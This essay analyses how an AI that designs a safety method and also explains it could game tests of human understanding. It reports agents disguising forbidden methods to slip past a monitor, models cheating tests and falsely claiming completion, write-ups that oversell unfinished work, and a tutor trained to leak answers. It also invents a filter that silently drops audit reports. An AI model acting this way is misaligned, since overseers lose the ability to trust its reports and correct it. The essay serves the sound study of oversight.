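# Gaming tests of human understanding when an AI writes both the method and the explanation

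## The method, the explanation and the test

AI systems now do part of the research into making other AI systems safe. They propose training methods, write the code, run the experiments and write up the results. Researchers call this automated alignment research, where "alignment" means getting an AI system to do what the people responsible for it intend. Someone who wants to use a method designed by an AI will often learn how it works from the same AI's explanation. One possible safeguard is to test that person's understanding of the method and use it only if they pass.

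The AI chooses what the person learns, so it could, intentionally or not, prepare people for the test without helping them understand the method. Few experiments have tested exactly this arrangement on people, so most of the evidence comes from similar cases, some of which used a language model in place of the human learner.

### When a measurement is enough

Nobody needs to understand a method if they can measure everything they want from it. A project from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic comes close to this. In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described AI agents that they had built from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. They set the agents to work on ten known faults of language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth). Each agent proposed a training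 method and applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items with a fixed way of scoring. For each benchmark it computed how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before the new training, and the optimum is a perfect score. The program combined the fractions by their geometric mean, so a method that left any benchmark at or below its baseline got zero overall. Chen and colleagues also hid one benchmark per fault from the agents. The top-ranked method beat the original model on these hidden benchmarks for all ten faults.

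In this set-up, Chen and colleagues write, "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". Before training, each agent writes a short paper explaining its method so that a person can follow it, and an AI monitor rejects the paper if the code does something materially different. But no person has to pass a test on the paper, and a method can top the ranking even if nobody has read about it.

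This works only for what the benchmarks cover. The project rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, yet the winning methods scored lower than the original model on an instruction-following benchmark for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. They passed the check because, with 200 prompts, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to be distinguishable from noise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may harm abilities they did not measure, and that some faults have no benchmark.

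The essay *Automation collapse* raises a more general version of this worry. It compares two ways of checking a safety method that an AI wrote. In the first, people look only at experimental results. Somebody still has to argue that an unsafe system would have failed the experiments, and the essay lists several reasons why that argument is hard to make. In the second, people read and check the method itself, including the AI's prose about why it works. This check depends heavily on their ability to follow and judge an AI's arguments, so they have good reason to test whether they understood what they read.

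### An invented example

Suppose a company asks an AI to clean the text on which it will train its next model. The AI designs a filter that keeps or drops each document. It tells the company's engineers that the filter drops spam, which is true. But the filter also drops reports of AI systems failing audits, which make up 1 in 200 ordinary documents, and the AI's explanation does not mention them. A model trained on the remaining text will have read almost nothing about how systems like itself fail audits, which is a problem if the company later wants its help with one. No company or AI system is known to have done this.

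The filter would do well on a spam benchmark, but there is no benchmark for missing audit reports because nobody thought they might go missing.

The explainer is the AI, which designed the method and wrote the explanation. The examinee is an engineer who learns about the filter from that explanation and then takes a test. The examiner is the person or system that writes or asks the questions.

### Three kinds of test

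A simulatability test checks whether someone can predict a given system's output on a given input. For example, an examiner might show an engineer a web page advertising cut-price watches and ask whether the filter will keep it or drop it. The examiner can find the right answer by running the filter, so marking is easy and leaves little room for dispute. An engineer who believes the AI's explanation will answer this question correctly, and will also correctly predict what the filter does with 199 of every 200 ordinary documents.

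A prediction test is wider, and checks whether someone can say what will happen if people use or change the method in a stated way. It might ask, "We train one model on the filtered text and another on the unfiltered text. What will the first model know less about?" The engineer will probably answer "scams and advertising", which is correct but misses the part that matters. Checking the answer also takes much more work, since somebody has to train two models and compare them.

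In a teach-back test, the learner explains the material in their own words. For example, an engineer might be asked to "tell a new colleague what the filter removes, and how it decides." If the person marking the answer knows only what the explainer wrote, an engineer who paraphrases the explanation gets full marks, whether or not the answer mentions audit reports.

### Why an explanation might coach

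Gaming a test means raising the score without raising the ability that the score is supposed to show. Coaching is gaming through teaching, where the examinee learns things that produce right answers on the test but doesn't understand the method any better. An explainer can coach intentionally or unintentionally, and the two cases are worth distinguishing.

In the intended case, the AI knows that its filter drops audit reports, wants them gone, and writes an explanation that gives the engineers no reason to ask. There is a little evidence that AI agents will misdescribe a method to get it past a reader. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that their agents proposed. Most of the 39 were simple re-runs in hope of a lucky score. In eight, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a plan that the rules forbade, and in ten it copied a benchmark's format into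 its training data while trying to slip past the monitor (some cases involved more than one of these). None of the disguised methods reached the top three in its ranking. The agents were trying to fool another AI, not a person, and they were after a better score rather than some hidden aim of their own. The count also leaves out any attempts that Chen and colleagues didn't catch.

The unintended case requires only that an AI's makers trained or selected it for work that people approve of, not that the AI wishes to deceive anybody. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, argues for this. It sets aside AIs that scheme, meaning AIs that covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective, and looks at tasks where there is no clear standard for a good answer and human judgement of the answers is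 systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a stronger one.

Training an AI on people's ratings of such work makes the errors that reviewers spot rarer, because reviewers mark the work down for them. Errors they miss don't lower the rating, so training doesn't remove them. After many rounds, the remaining errors are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. The work may well contain fewer errors in total than when training began, but a reviewer's failure to find one is now weaker evidence that the work is correct.

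The same thing can happen to an explanation. Suppose the AI learned from labelled examples that repetitive text full of tables tends to be spam, and audit reports also look like that. The AI drafts several explanations. In one, it admits that the filter probably removes some formal documents too, and that it has not worked out which. In another, it says only that the filter removes spam. Reviewers prefer the short, confident draft, so the engineers study that one, and an AI trained on such preferences will write more explanations like it.

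Bowkis and colleagues present an argument, not an experiment, but they cite measurements by AI developers. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are a harsh test, and Bowkis and colleagues grant that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) bears more directly on explanations. It was written by a researcher who had used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 heavily on difficult projects and found that the agents oversold unfinished work. Their write-ups sometimes convinced AI reviewers that an agent had achieved something it had not, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer to look for exactly that kind of cheating. Yet when he asked an agent directly whether it had completed all its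 instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not. He attributes the overselling to training that rewarded the appearance of success, and it doesn't look much like a plan to deceive. The evidence is one person's experience on unusually hard tasks. He also thought it about 70% likely that these exact behaviours would largely disappear within a year, but he expected similar ones to persist where the work is very hard to check.

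The cause of coaching matters in practice, probably because it affects how the AI responds to direct questions. If the AI merely learned to write what reviewers like, an engineer who asks "does the filter drop anything besides spam?" may well get an honest answer, but if it means to mislead, the engineer has only told it which question to prepare for.

### Checking work that one could not have done

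An obvious objection is that people rely every day on work they could not have done themselves, and mostly it goes fine. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost none to check. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, similarly argues in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are bad at finding bugs in code, but if a language model points to a possible bug, they can much more easily tell whether it is real.

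The dispute over whether this carries over to alignment research is old by the field's standards. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (johnswentworth, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that people who hand the job to an AI are like a client who doesn't know enough to ask for the right thing. Worse, such a client does not notice when the work is bad, and so cannot improve it by trial and error. Jonathan Paulson objected in the comments that this "proves way too much". No single person could design an iPhone or a modern aeroplane, but companies build both by delegating work that the people in charge could not do.

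johnswentworth was not persuaded. In his view outsourcing usually works because the client could have done the work, or is buying a fairly standard product, or only needs to keep up appearances. Where clients really are ignorant, what protects them is that other experts can spot bad work: placebos fool patients easily, and doctors rather less so. Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, thought the thing that counts is whether success is easy to see. The moon landing was enormously hard to engineer, but anybody could tell whether the astronauts had come back. The same commenter then conceded that alignment has no such plain sign of success at present, which leaves the two of them closer than they first appear.

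In the filter example, the reply that checking is easier than doing holds only if somebody has named the fault. If somebody tells an engineer to search the dropped documents for audit reports, she will find them in a minute, so checking is easy, as in Leike's bug example. Without the tip, she has to read dropped documents and hope to notice the problem. If spam and ordinary documents are equally common, only one dropped document in 201 is an audit report, so reading 50 of them gives her about a 22% chance of seeing even one. If she does see one, she might well take it for a stray mistake. An explanation shaped by approval is unlikely to name the fault for her.

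A commenter on johnswentworth's later post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) placed the risk in work that a reviewer feels sure about but has misjudged. I think this is right, at least for code review, because a reviewer who is unsure can ask for an explanation or send the work back.

That commenter expected such cases to be rare with a good reviewer. This may be true of work by human colleagues, but the argument of Bowkis and colleagues gives reason to expect more such cases from an AI trained on approval, because those are the errors its training leaves in place.

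Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that people rarely judge research on its contents alone. They often have good evidence that a human colleague was honestly trying to get it right, and they rely on it. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI, so the reader has to rely more on the work itself.

Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing johnswentworth's 2023 post, found it uncharitable to the other side, since understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. She considered an AI trained to explain its answers in whatever way is most useful to its audience, which would seem to remove much of the client's ignorance. But she doubted whether that training would carry over to alignment research, where the audience knows too little to test the result. The training also requires some score for usefulness, and an obvious candidate is how well people do on a test afterwards. The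 AI would then be under the same pressure that Bowkis and colleagues describe, with the test in place of the reviewer.

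## What a passing score is evidence of

A test of understanding needs a definition of understanding. The philosopher Alison Hills gives one in *Understanding Why* (2016) that suits testing because it refers to things a person can do. On her account, someone who understands why something happens has a correct belief about the reason and can also follow another person's explanation, explain the reason in their own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar case.

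Suppose the spam filter drops audit reports because their tables make them look like spam. An engineer who understands this can follow a colleague's account of it and explain it to someone else. If the company later adds school inspection reports to its text, and these are also full of tables, she will expect the filter to drop many of them.

Each ability roughly matches a kind of test. Simple questions right after the reading show whether the reader followed the explanation, and a teach-back test shows whether she can put it in her own words. Simulatability and prediction tests require her to draw conclusions about new cases. But the match depends on the questions, since a simulatability test that uses only documents discussed in the explanation requires no new conclusions.

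An engineer can also understand one part of a method and not another. She may know exactly why the filter drops adverts for cut-price watches but not know that it drops audit reports. A test gives evidence only about the parts its questions cover.

### Prediction, recital and trust

An engineer who falsely believes that the filter drops only spam still gets nearly every prediction right. Another who has memorised the sentence "the filter penalises low lexical diversity and dense tabular structure" can write it down in a test without knowing what lexical diversity is.

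A true belief taken on trust is harder to tell from understanding. Suppose a reliable colleague tells an engineer that the filter drops audit reports because of how someone labelled its training examples. She believes this, it is true, and many people would say she knows it. But she can't say which other documents the filter will drop for the same reason, or which labels the company should change.

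An examiner can expose all of these by asking about something the explanation didn't cover. An audit report among the test documents would expose the false belief. The engineer who memorised the sentence would struggle to say what it implies about a particular page, and the one who trusted her colleague would struggle to say how to repair the filter.

### The viva and the lookup table

Alan Turing (1950) discussed this use of questions when he proposed the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He pointed out that examiners already use a version with only one respondent, the oral examination or viva voce, to find out whether someone understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

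In Turing's imaginary viva, the candidate has written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether a spring day would do as well, and the candidate answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan, but the candidate objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and the candidate replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. This questioning is hard to prepare for by memorising, because each question changes the case a little and depends on the last answer.

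The nearest experiment on whether live questioning helps the questioner found no statistically significant advantage. In *Judging the Judges* (2025), Rathi, Bergen and Jones had undergraduates question a person or an AI by text for up to five minutes and then guess which it was. Other participants read the transcripts and made the same guess. The questioners were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found a gap of 16 points, but it drew the two groups from different populations. Telling people from machines is a different task from finding out whether someone understands a method. The readers also benefited from the questioners' follow-up questions, so the result doesn't show how a viva compares with a fixed list of questions.

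In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that would pass even a viva. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour and keeps the ones in which one side's replies are all sensible. Each time the examiner types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and replies with the next line. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though its replies are as good as the programmers could make them.

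Block compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies that somebody else thought of. But the person at the other end of a radio has to hear the questions, while the programmers finish their work before the examiner begins. An AI that writes an explanation is in the same position as the programmers, because if an engineer answers from a memorised explanation, the AI did the thinking in advance. Block also gives a human example, a person who understands only English and has memorised replies in Chinese.

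The machine is a problem for a definition of understanding by abilities, since it can apparently do everything on Hills's list for at least an hour. Block answers that how a system produces its replies matters, as well as which replies it can produce. A later reply to him, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its internal processes. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that the machine is so obviously stupid. An automatic procedure might have produced the table by optimising a computer model of a mind, in which case nobody could dismiss the possibility that it is intelligent.

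This dispute hardly matters when we test engineers, because nobody could memorise such a table. Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, so an hour's conversation of 100 sentences could go 10^1500 ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible.

But a real test can be small enough for the table to be practical. If an examiner draws the questions from a known pool of 200 documents and the only answers are "keep" and "drop", 200 stored answers are enough to pass. A rule such as "drop the adverts" might do almost as well. Block himself suggests that a few stored conversations and some tricks could match most people, who get bored and misread sentences.

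McDermott also notes that the table works only if the conversation has a fixed time limit and the judges can't compare notes. Both conditions suggest ways to catch coached engineers. If a viva runs past its expected end, they may run out of memorised answers. If ten engineers answer an unusual question with the same odd phrase, they probably got it from the explanation.

### An unexplained rule and a slow answer

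Suppose an engineer has noticed that the filter drops every document in which tables take up more than a fifth of the lines. She can't explain why, but her rule has always predicted correctly, for audit reports as well as spam. If the company retrains the filter on new labels, her rule may stop working without any warning she could recognise.

Her correct predictions are stronger evidence that she understands the system when it is harder to predict by other means. Turing described a small program on the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried. Somebody who managed this would very likely have worked out what the program does. The filter is much easier to predict, so a high score on ordinary documents is much weaker evidence.

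Some people also fail the test even though they understand the method. An engineer who could work out over an afternoon that the filter will drop school inspection reports might run out of time on a test that allows 90 seconds a question. Turing called it a fallacy to assume that all the consequences of a fact come to mind as soon as the fact does. Block likewise separates having a capacity from using it. He notes that an intelligent system could fail his test because it was paralysed, or because it believed that acting intelligently was against its interests. Engineers mostly fail for more ordinary reasons, such as tiredness or a badly worded question. The slow engineer's failure would matter if her job required an answer in 90 seconds, but approving a training method does not require that speed.

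So passing is neither necessary for understanding nor sufficient for it. It can still be strong evidence.

### How much a pass should change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives the probability that someone who passed understands the method:

P(understands | pass) = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the probability, before the test, that she understands. The pass rate is a among people who understand and b among people who don't. b is never quite zero. For example, on a test of ten keep-or-drop questions with a pass mark of eight, someone who guesses every answer passes about 5% of the time.

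In an invented example, half of 200 engineers understand the method, so p is 0.5. With either explanation, 90% of those who understand it pass. Of the others, 20% pass after an ordinary explanation and 85% pass after a coaching explanation. About 82% of the engineers who pass after an ordinary explanation therefore understand the method, compared with about 51% after coaching, so coaching makes a pass weaker evidence of understanding.

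| | Ordinary explanation | Coaching explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and pass | 90 | 90 |
| Don't understand and pass | 20 | 85 |
| All passes | 110 | 175 |
| Share of passes that come from understanding | 82% | 51% |

Before the test, a randomly chosen engineer had a 50% chance of understanding the method. A pass raises this to 82% after the ordinary explanation, but only to 51% after the coaching explanation. A pass after coaching is therefore almost no evidence of understanding, even though coaching doesn't change the results of anyone who understands. Failures also become less informative. An engineer who fails after the ordinary explanation has an 11% chance of understanding the method, compared with 40% after the coaching explanation.

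The company can't detect this from the pass rate, which rises from 55% to 87.5%. If b had stayed at 20%, the same rise would have meant that about 96% of the engineers now understood the method. An excellent explanation and a coaching explanation can therefore produce the same number of passes. To tell them apart, the company needs another measure of understanding, at least for a sample of the engineers.

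More questions of the same kind won't help much. The ratio a/b measures how strongly a pass indicates understanding, and coaching lowers it from 4.5 to about 1.06. Even if the tests were independent, an engineer would have to pass about 26 coached tests to provide as much evidence as one uncoached pass. They probably aren't independent, since an engineer who has learnt "it drops spam" will get every question about spam right.

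The prior matters too. If only one engineer in five understands the method, a pass on the uncoached test raises the probability that the engineer who passed understands it to 53%, while a pass on the coached test raises it only to 21%.

### What counts as gaming

Good teaching raises p, the share of people who understand, while gaming raises b, the pass rate among people who don't. The same explanation can do both, teaching some readers and coaching others to pass without understanding.

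An explanation can leave things out without gaming the test, since every explanation is incomplete. An engineer who reads the AI's franker draft, with its admission about formal documents, learns less than she would from a full account. But she learns where her knowledge stops, and she won't confidently give wrong answers about formal documents. The draft that mentions only spam becomes coaching if the test also omits formal documents and the company treats a pass as proof that the engineer understands the whole filter.

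Teaching what the test covers is also not gaming, provided the test covers the right things. If the AI expects a question about audit reports and therefore explains properly why the filter drops them, the engineer's understanding improves along with her score.

Cheating by the examinee is a different problem. An engineer who copies from a colleague or looks up the answer key knows that she is cheating, and a supervisor in the room may be enough to stop her. Block's chess player is another example. He plays two grandmasters at once by repeating each one's moves against the other, so his results don't reflect his own skill. But an engineer whom the AI has coached can be entirely honest and may well feel that she understands, so watching her take the test will reveal nothing.

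The AI could also raise scores by changing the method. It might replace the filter with a simpler one that drops any document with more than three prices in it. Engineers would predict this filter better because there is less to know. That is a real gain, although somebody should check that the new filter still removes spam, since a filter that keeps every document is perfectly predictable and useless. But if the AI simplifies the filter's behaviour only on the documents that examiners tend to ask about, it is gaming the test, even if its explanation is entirely true, because the score rises while the engineers' ability to predict the filter in general barely changes.

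### Predictions or decisions

The company ultimately needs its engineers to decide correctly whether to use a filter, not to predict its output. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue that researchers should judge an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision. They treat people's ability to predict a model's output as a proxy.

To state a decision in their framework, one lists the possible actions, the possible states of the world and how probable each state is, and gives a score to every combination of action and state. Guo and colleagues then define three quantities:

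- The theoretic value is how much better an ideal reasoner would score with all the available information about each case than with only the prior probabilities.
- The human-complementary value is the part of the possible score that people's unaided decisions don't already capture.
- The behavioral value is the difference in people's actual scores with and without the explanation, which researchers can measure by giving it to a random half of them.

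Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from a model's input and output adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both, so the theoretic value doesn't depend on the explanation. Such an explanation can help people only because they don't extract everything from the raw information themselves.

Suppose the company has to decide whether to use each of many filters, and 40% of them remove something it needs. Using a harmless filter scores 1, using a harmful one scores −2, and rejecting one scores 0. Someone who knows only the 40% figure should reject them all, because using them all would average −0.2. An ideal reasoner with full information would use only the harmless ones and average 0.6, so the theoretic value is 0.6.

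Suppose engineers who have read no explanation reject every filter, and engineers who have read the AI's explanations use every filter. The explanations lower the average from 0 to −0.2, so their behavioral value is negative. But they may also make engineers much better at predicting what each filter does with ordinary documents, in which case a simulatability test would record an improvement even though the engineers' decisions got worse.

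Real decisions often don't improve with explanations either. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions by people, in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. They also reanalysed two experiments. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, which they did badly without help. Highlighting the words that mattered to the AI raised their accuracy by 10 points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the second, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by 2 points at most. Most of those explanations contained little information beyond what people's own judgements already captured.

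The hotel experiment also shows why a better decision doesn't prove understanding. Highlighting words at random raised accuracy by 7 points, and its confidence interval overlapped with that of the real highlights. But random highlights can't have taught people how the AI reached its verdict.

Guo and colleagues also tried their approach on an alignment task, using an LLM simulator, a language model that stands in for a person. The simulator had to decide whether a model had been trained on toxic comments, using descriptions of patterns in the model's internal activity. Giving it one description did not improve its accuracy, and giving it five improved accuracy by 4 points, far less than an ideal reasoner could have gained from them. This shows that the framework can handle such a decision, but it is weak evidence of how people would do.

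Testing engineers' decisions is difficult mainly because somebody has to know the right answer, and for a new safety method often nobody does. One way round this is to plant faults in some filters and see whether engineers who have read the AI's explanations reject the faulty ones. This requires many filters, because an engineer who guesses will be right about half the time. It also assumes that the planted faults resemble those an AI would leave in a filter or omit from its explanation.

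Prediction questions take much less work, and they can serve the same purpose if the decision depends on the answers. No company would reject a spam filter for dropping an advert for cut-price watches, so an engineer's answer to a question about that advert reveals little about whether she should be trusted to accept or reject the filter. If she correctly predicts that the filter will keep almost no audit reports, she has a reason to reject it.

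## Explanations that contain the answers

An explanation that contains the answers to a test can raise the score without teaching anything. Researchers call this leakage. It is the crudest form of coaching and the easiest to measure, although most measurements come from experiments in which a language model took the test instead of a person.

### How a leak raises the score

Suppose an examiner shows an engineer 100 documents and asks which ones the filter keeps. She has read nothing about the filter and gets 70 right. A second, equally able engineer sees the same documents, each with a note from the AI. One note reads, "The filter dropped this document because it is Tuesday." The reason is nonsense, but the first five words answer the question, and the second engineer gets all 100 right.

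The usual simulatability score is the difference between two accuracies:

simulatability score = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Here it is 100% − 70%, or 30 points, the most that any explanation could have earned. A true account of how the filter weighs tables and prices would probably have earned less than these useless notes, because the engineer would have had to apply it herself and would sometimes have made mistakes.

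In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) used this difference to compare explanations of programs that judge, for example, whether evidence supports a claim. Because written explanations shown during the test could leak the answer, they used only explanations that highlight important parts of the text. This removes plain statements of the answer, but the choice of highlighted words can still encode it. If an AI always highlighted the first word of a document that the filter keeps and the last word of one that it drops, anyone who noticed the pattern could answer every question.

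### Separating the answer from the reason

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to correct the score for leaks. The researchers studied language models that answered common-sense questions, or judged how two sentences were logically related, and wrote a short explanation of each answer. They trained another language model, the LLM simulator, to predict each answer from the question alone, the explanation alone or both. If it could predict the answer from the explanation alone, they counted the explanation as leaking.

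One question asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and offered "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". The explanation was that running too hard is likely to leave you exhausted, which gives the answer away even to someone who hasn't read the question.

Banning leaks altogether would not help, because a good reason for an answer usually reveals the answer. By the same measure, explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time for the common-sense questions and 97% for the pairs of sentences. "The filter dropped this page because it is nothing but a list of prices" also leaks, but an engineer would learn something from it.

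Hase and colleagues therefore sorted the explanations into leaking and non-leaking ones, worked out the average gain in accuracy within each group, and took the plain average of the two:

leakage-adjusted score = ½ × (average gain from leaking explanations + average gain from non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 80 of the AI's 100 notes leak and 20 don't, and engineers without notes get 70% right in both groups. The leaking notes raise this to 100%, while the others are misleading and lower it to 60%. The usual score is the average change across all 100 notes, which is 22 points because most of the notes leak. The adjusted score gives the two groups equal weight, so it is (30 − 10) / 2 = 10 points.

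The adjustment made a large difference. Before the adjustment, the simulator predicted 92.3% of the answers to the common-sense questions with one model's explanations and 90.1% with explanations written by people. Afterward, the human explanations scored 14.7 points and the model's explanations scored −1.3, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

An explainer can't raise its adjusted score merely by leaking the answer more often. But the leaking group still accounts for half of the score, and an explanation that only restates the answer still earns credit there. The adjusted score is therefore better for comparing explanations than for deciding whether any of them taught the reader anything.

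It also depends on the simulator detecting the leaks. Three of the researchers took the simulator's place for 600 examples. They could predict the answer from the explanation alone in 428 of them, and the simulator had failed to do so in 87 of those 428. So a language model that checks explanations for leaks may miss some that a person would catch.

A company also cannot rely on readers to give lower ratings to explanations that leak the answer. Hase and colleagues asked paid online workers to rate explanations on a five-point scale, and the workers rated those that gave away the answer slightly higher, by less than a fifth of a point. The adjusted score had no clear relation to the ratings.

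### Taking the explanation away

A more direct remedy is to remove the explanation before the test begins. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) did this with three commercial language models as simulators. They predicted the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that names a person's profession from a short biography.

The simulator first received a description of the task, sometimes with a general explanation of the classifier. In most versions it then saw 20 biographies with the classifier's answers, and some of these versions included an explanation with each answer. Finally it had to predict the classifier's answers for 20 new biographies without explanations. The researchers chose the biographies so that the classifier was wrong about half of them. Otherwise a simulator could have scored well by naming each person's real profession.

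The explanations were "concept-based". A program looked for recurring patterns in the classifier's internal activity, labeled each one with the words that triggered it most strongly, and reported how much the pattern counted for or against each profession.

These explanations made no detectable difference to the scores of GPT-4o-mini, the main simulator, when it could see the names of the professions. The researchers suspected that it was ignoring the explanations and classifying the biographies on its own, so they replaced the names with codes ("surgeon" became "Class_0"). Explanations then clearly raised the scores, and the same method of finding concepts scored highest with all three simulators. The simulators now seemed to be learning from the explanations.

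### A list of names beats the real explanations

In September 2026, some of the same researchers returned to the question in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026). They used four open language models as simulators and six sets of texts, including biographies, news articles and film reviews. Besides concepts, they tested scores for how much each word mattered to the classifier, and reasons written in prose. As before, the classifier was wrong about half of the texts. For comparison, they gave each simulator a prompt containing only the task and the names of the classes, with no explanation and no examples of the classifier's answers.

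The bare prompt scored above 70% on several sets of texts. A simulator that always gave the true answer would score 50%, so a score of 70% means the bare prompt matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without showing the simulator any of the classifier's answers. Presumably a text that misleads one language model often misleads another.

Explanations added little to this. Concepts generally raised the scores of three simulators by one to three points, and written reasons did not reliably help. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with most kinds of explanation. Between any two kinds of prompt, the simulators gave the same answers 77% to 90% of the time on average.

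The film reviews show most clearly that the simulators were judging the reviews for themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. Given the bare prompt, every simulator named the review's true sentiment more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier only about half the time. Explicitly telling a simulator to copy the classifier, even where it disagreed, generally lowered its score.

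The content of the explanations also seemed to make little difference. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method listed words such as "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against "dentist", while another listed "D.D.S." and "teeth" as evidence for it. Simulators averaged 71.2% with both, although the second method's explanations sound far more useful.

Poché and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the simulators ignored the explanations. The explanations may instead have contained little that the simulators didn't already know. The explanations helped most where classes such as anger and annoyance were hard to tell apart and a simulator's own judgement was less reliable.

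Hiding the class names created a different problem. The researchers wrote a dummy explanation in which the only "concept" for each class was the class's name, so Class_0 was linked only to "surgeon". A simulator given this explanation can read a new biography, decide from general knowledge that the person is a surgeon, and answer "Class_0" without any information about how the classifier reaches its answers.

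The dummy, a bare list of names, did no better than no explanation when the names were visible. When they were hidden, it beat every real method in tests with the simulator Qwen-3.5-9B, scoring 13.8 points more than no explanation and 2.2 points more than the best real method. That method's entire gain of about 11.6 points could have come from words such as "dentistry", which reveal the profession behind each code. Deleting the class names from the explanations wouldn't solve this, because "teeth" identifies the dentist just as well.

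The same could happen to engineers. Suppose an examiner relabels the filter's two outputs "A" and "B" so that nobody can pass just by recognising spam. If the explanation is simply "B means spam", engineers can pass that way again.

Poché and colleagues recommend several controls for tests of this kind:

- Include more of the cases that the classifier gets wrong, since these reveal how it differs from other systems.
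- Test a dummy explanation that only leaks, and check that the real ones beat it.
- Use several simulators, preferably strong ones, and report the results for each separately.
- Repeat the test often enough for stable results, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance.
- Choose tasks that are new, or hard enough that the simulator can't solve them from general knowledge.

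The first two would also work with people. Engineers know what spam looks like, so the company could give one group only the sentence "this is a spam filter" and compare their scores with those of engineers who studied the full explanation. If both groups score 95%, the explanation added nothing that the test could detect. The examiner could then replace half of the test documents with audit reports that the filter wrongly drops. Anyone who knows only that it is a spam filter would score about 50%.

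However, only one dropped document in 201 is an audit report, so someone who didn't already know what to look for would have to read about 4,000 dropped documents to collect 20 audit reports.

It is less clear how far the simulators' behaviour carries over to people. The simulators in the 2026 study had at most 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and they answered without reasoning step by step. The tasks were also probably in their training data. Larger models may be better at imitating a classifier when prompted to. The ConSim paper concedes that there is no proof that people would rank the explanations as its simulators did. Hase and colleagues earlier found that people were better at predicting answers given by people, and language models at predicting answers given by language models, with an average gap of about 13 points.

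### A tutor that gave the answers away

An explainer can also learn to leak if its training rewards it for the learner's test results. This happened with an AI tutor.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, had one language model tutor another in mathematics. They chose problems with a single numerical answer that the student model solved between 1% and 60% of the time on its own. The tutor and the student discussed a problem for up to 16 turns, and the student then wrote out a full solution. Apart from some small adjustments for formatting, the tutor's reward was:

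r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1)λ

The first term, r_sol, is the share of correct answers when the student attempts the problem eight times after the dialogue. The second, r_ped, is the verdict of a language model that judges the teaching. The model checks several times whether the tutor revealed too much and whether it taught in a suitable style, for instance without long lectures. If the dialogue passes every check, r_ped is 1 and the reward is r_sol. Otherwise, r_ped is 0 and the reward is r_sol minus λ, a penalty whose size the researchers choose.

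Suppose that in one dialogue the tutor writes out the solution, the student gets all eight attempts right, and the judge rejects the dialogue. The reward is 1 − λ. In another, the tutor gives only hints, the student gets five of eight attempts right, and the judge approves. The reward is 0.625. Giving the solution away gets the higher reward whenever λ is below 0.375. Its reward is 1 with λ = 0 and −0.5 with λ = 1.5.

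During training, a program ran eight dialogues for each problem and adjusted the tutor to make dialogues like the higher-reward ones more likely. The researchers then tested the tutors on 500 new problems. A different language model judged the dialogues, counting one as a leak if the tutor gave the answer or worked through key steps without involving the student.

| Tutor | Gain in the student's solve rate | Dialogues with a leak |
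|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 points | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

The tutor had instructions never to reveal the answer, but when there was no penalty for doing so, it revealed the answer in about nine out of ten dialogues. In one dialogue, its first message worked through every case of an equation and gave the final total. Other leaks looked more like teaching, such as asking "2+3=?" when that sum was the only step left for the student to do.

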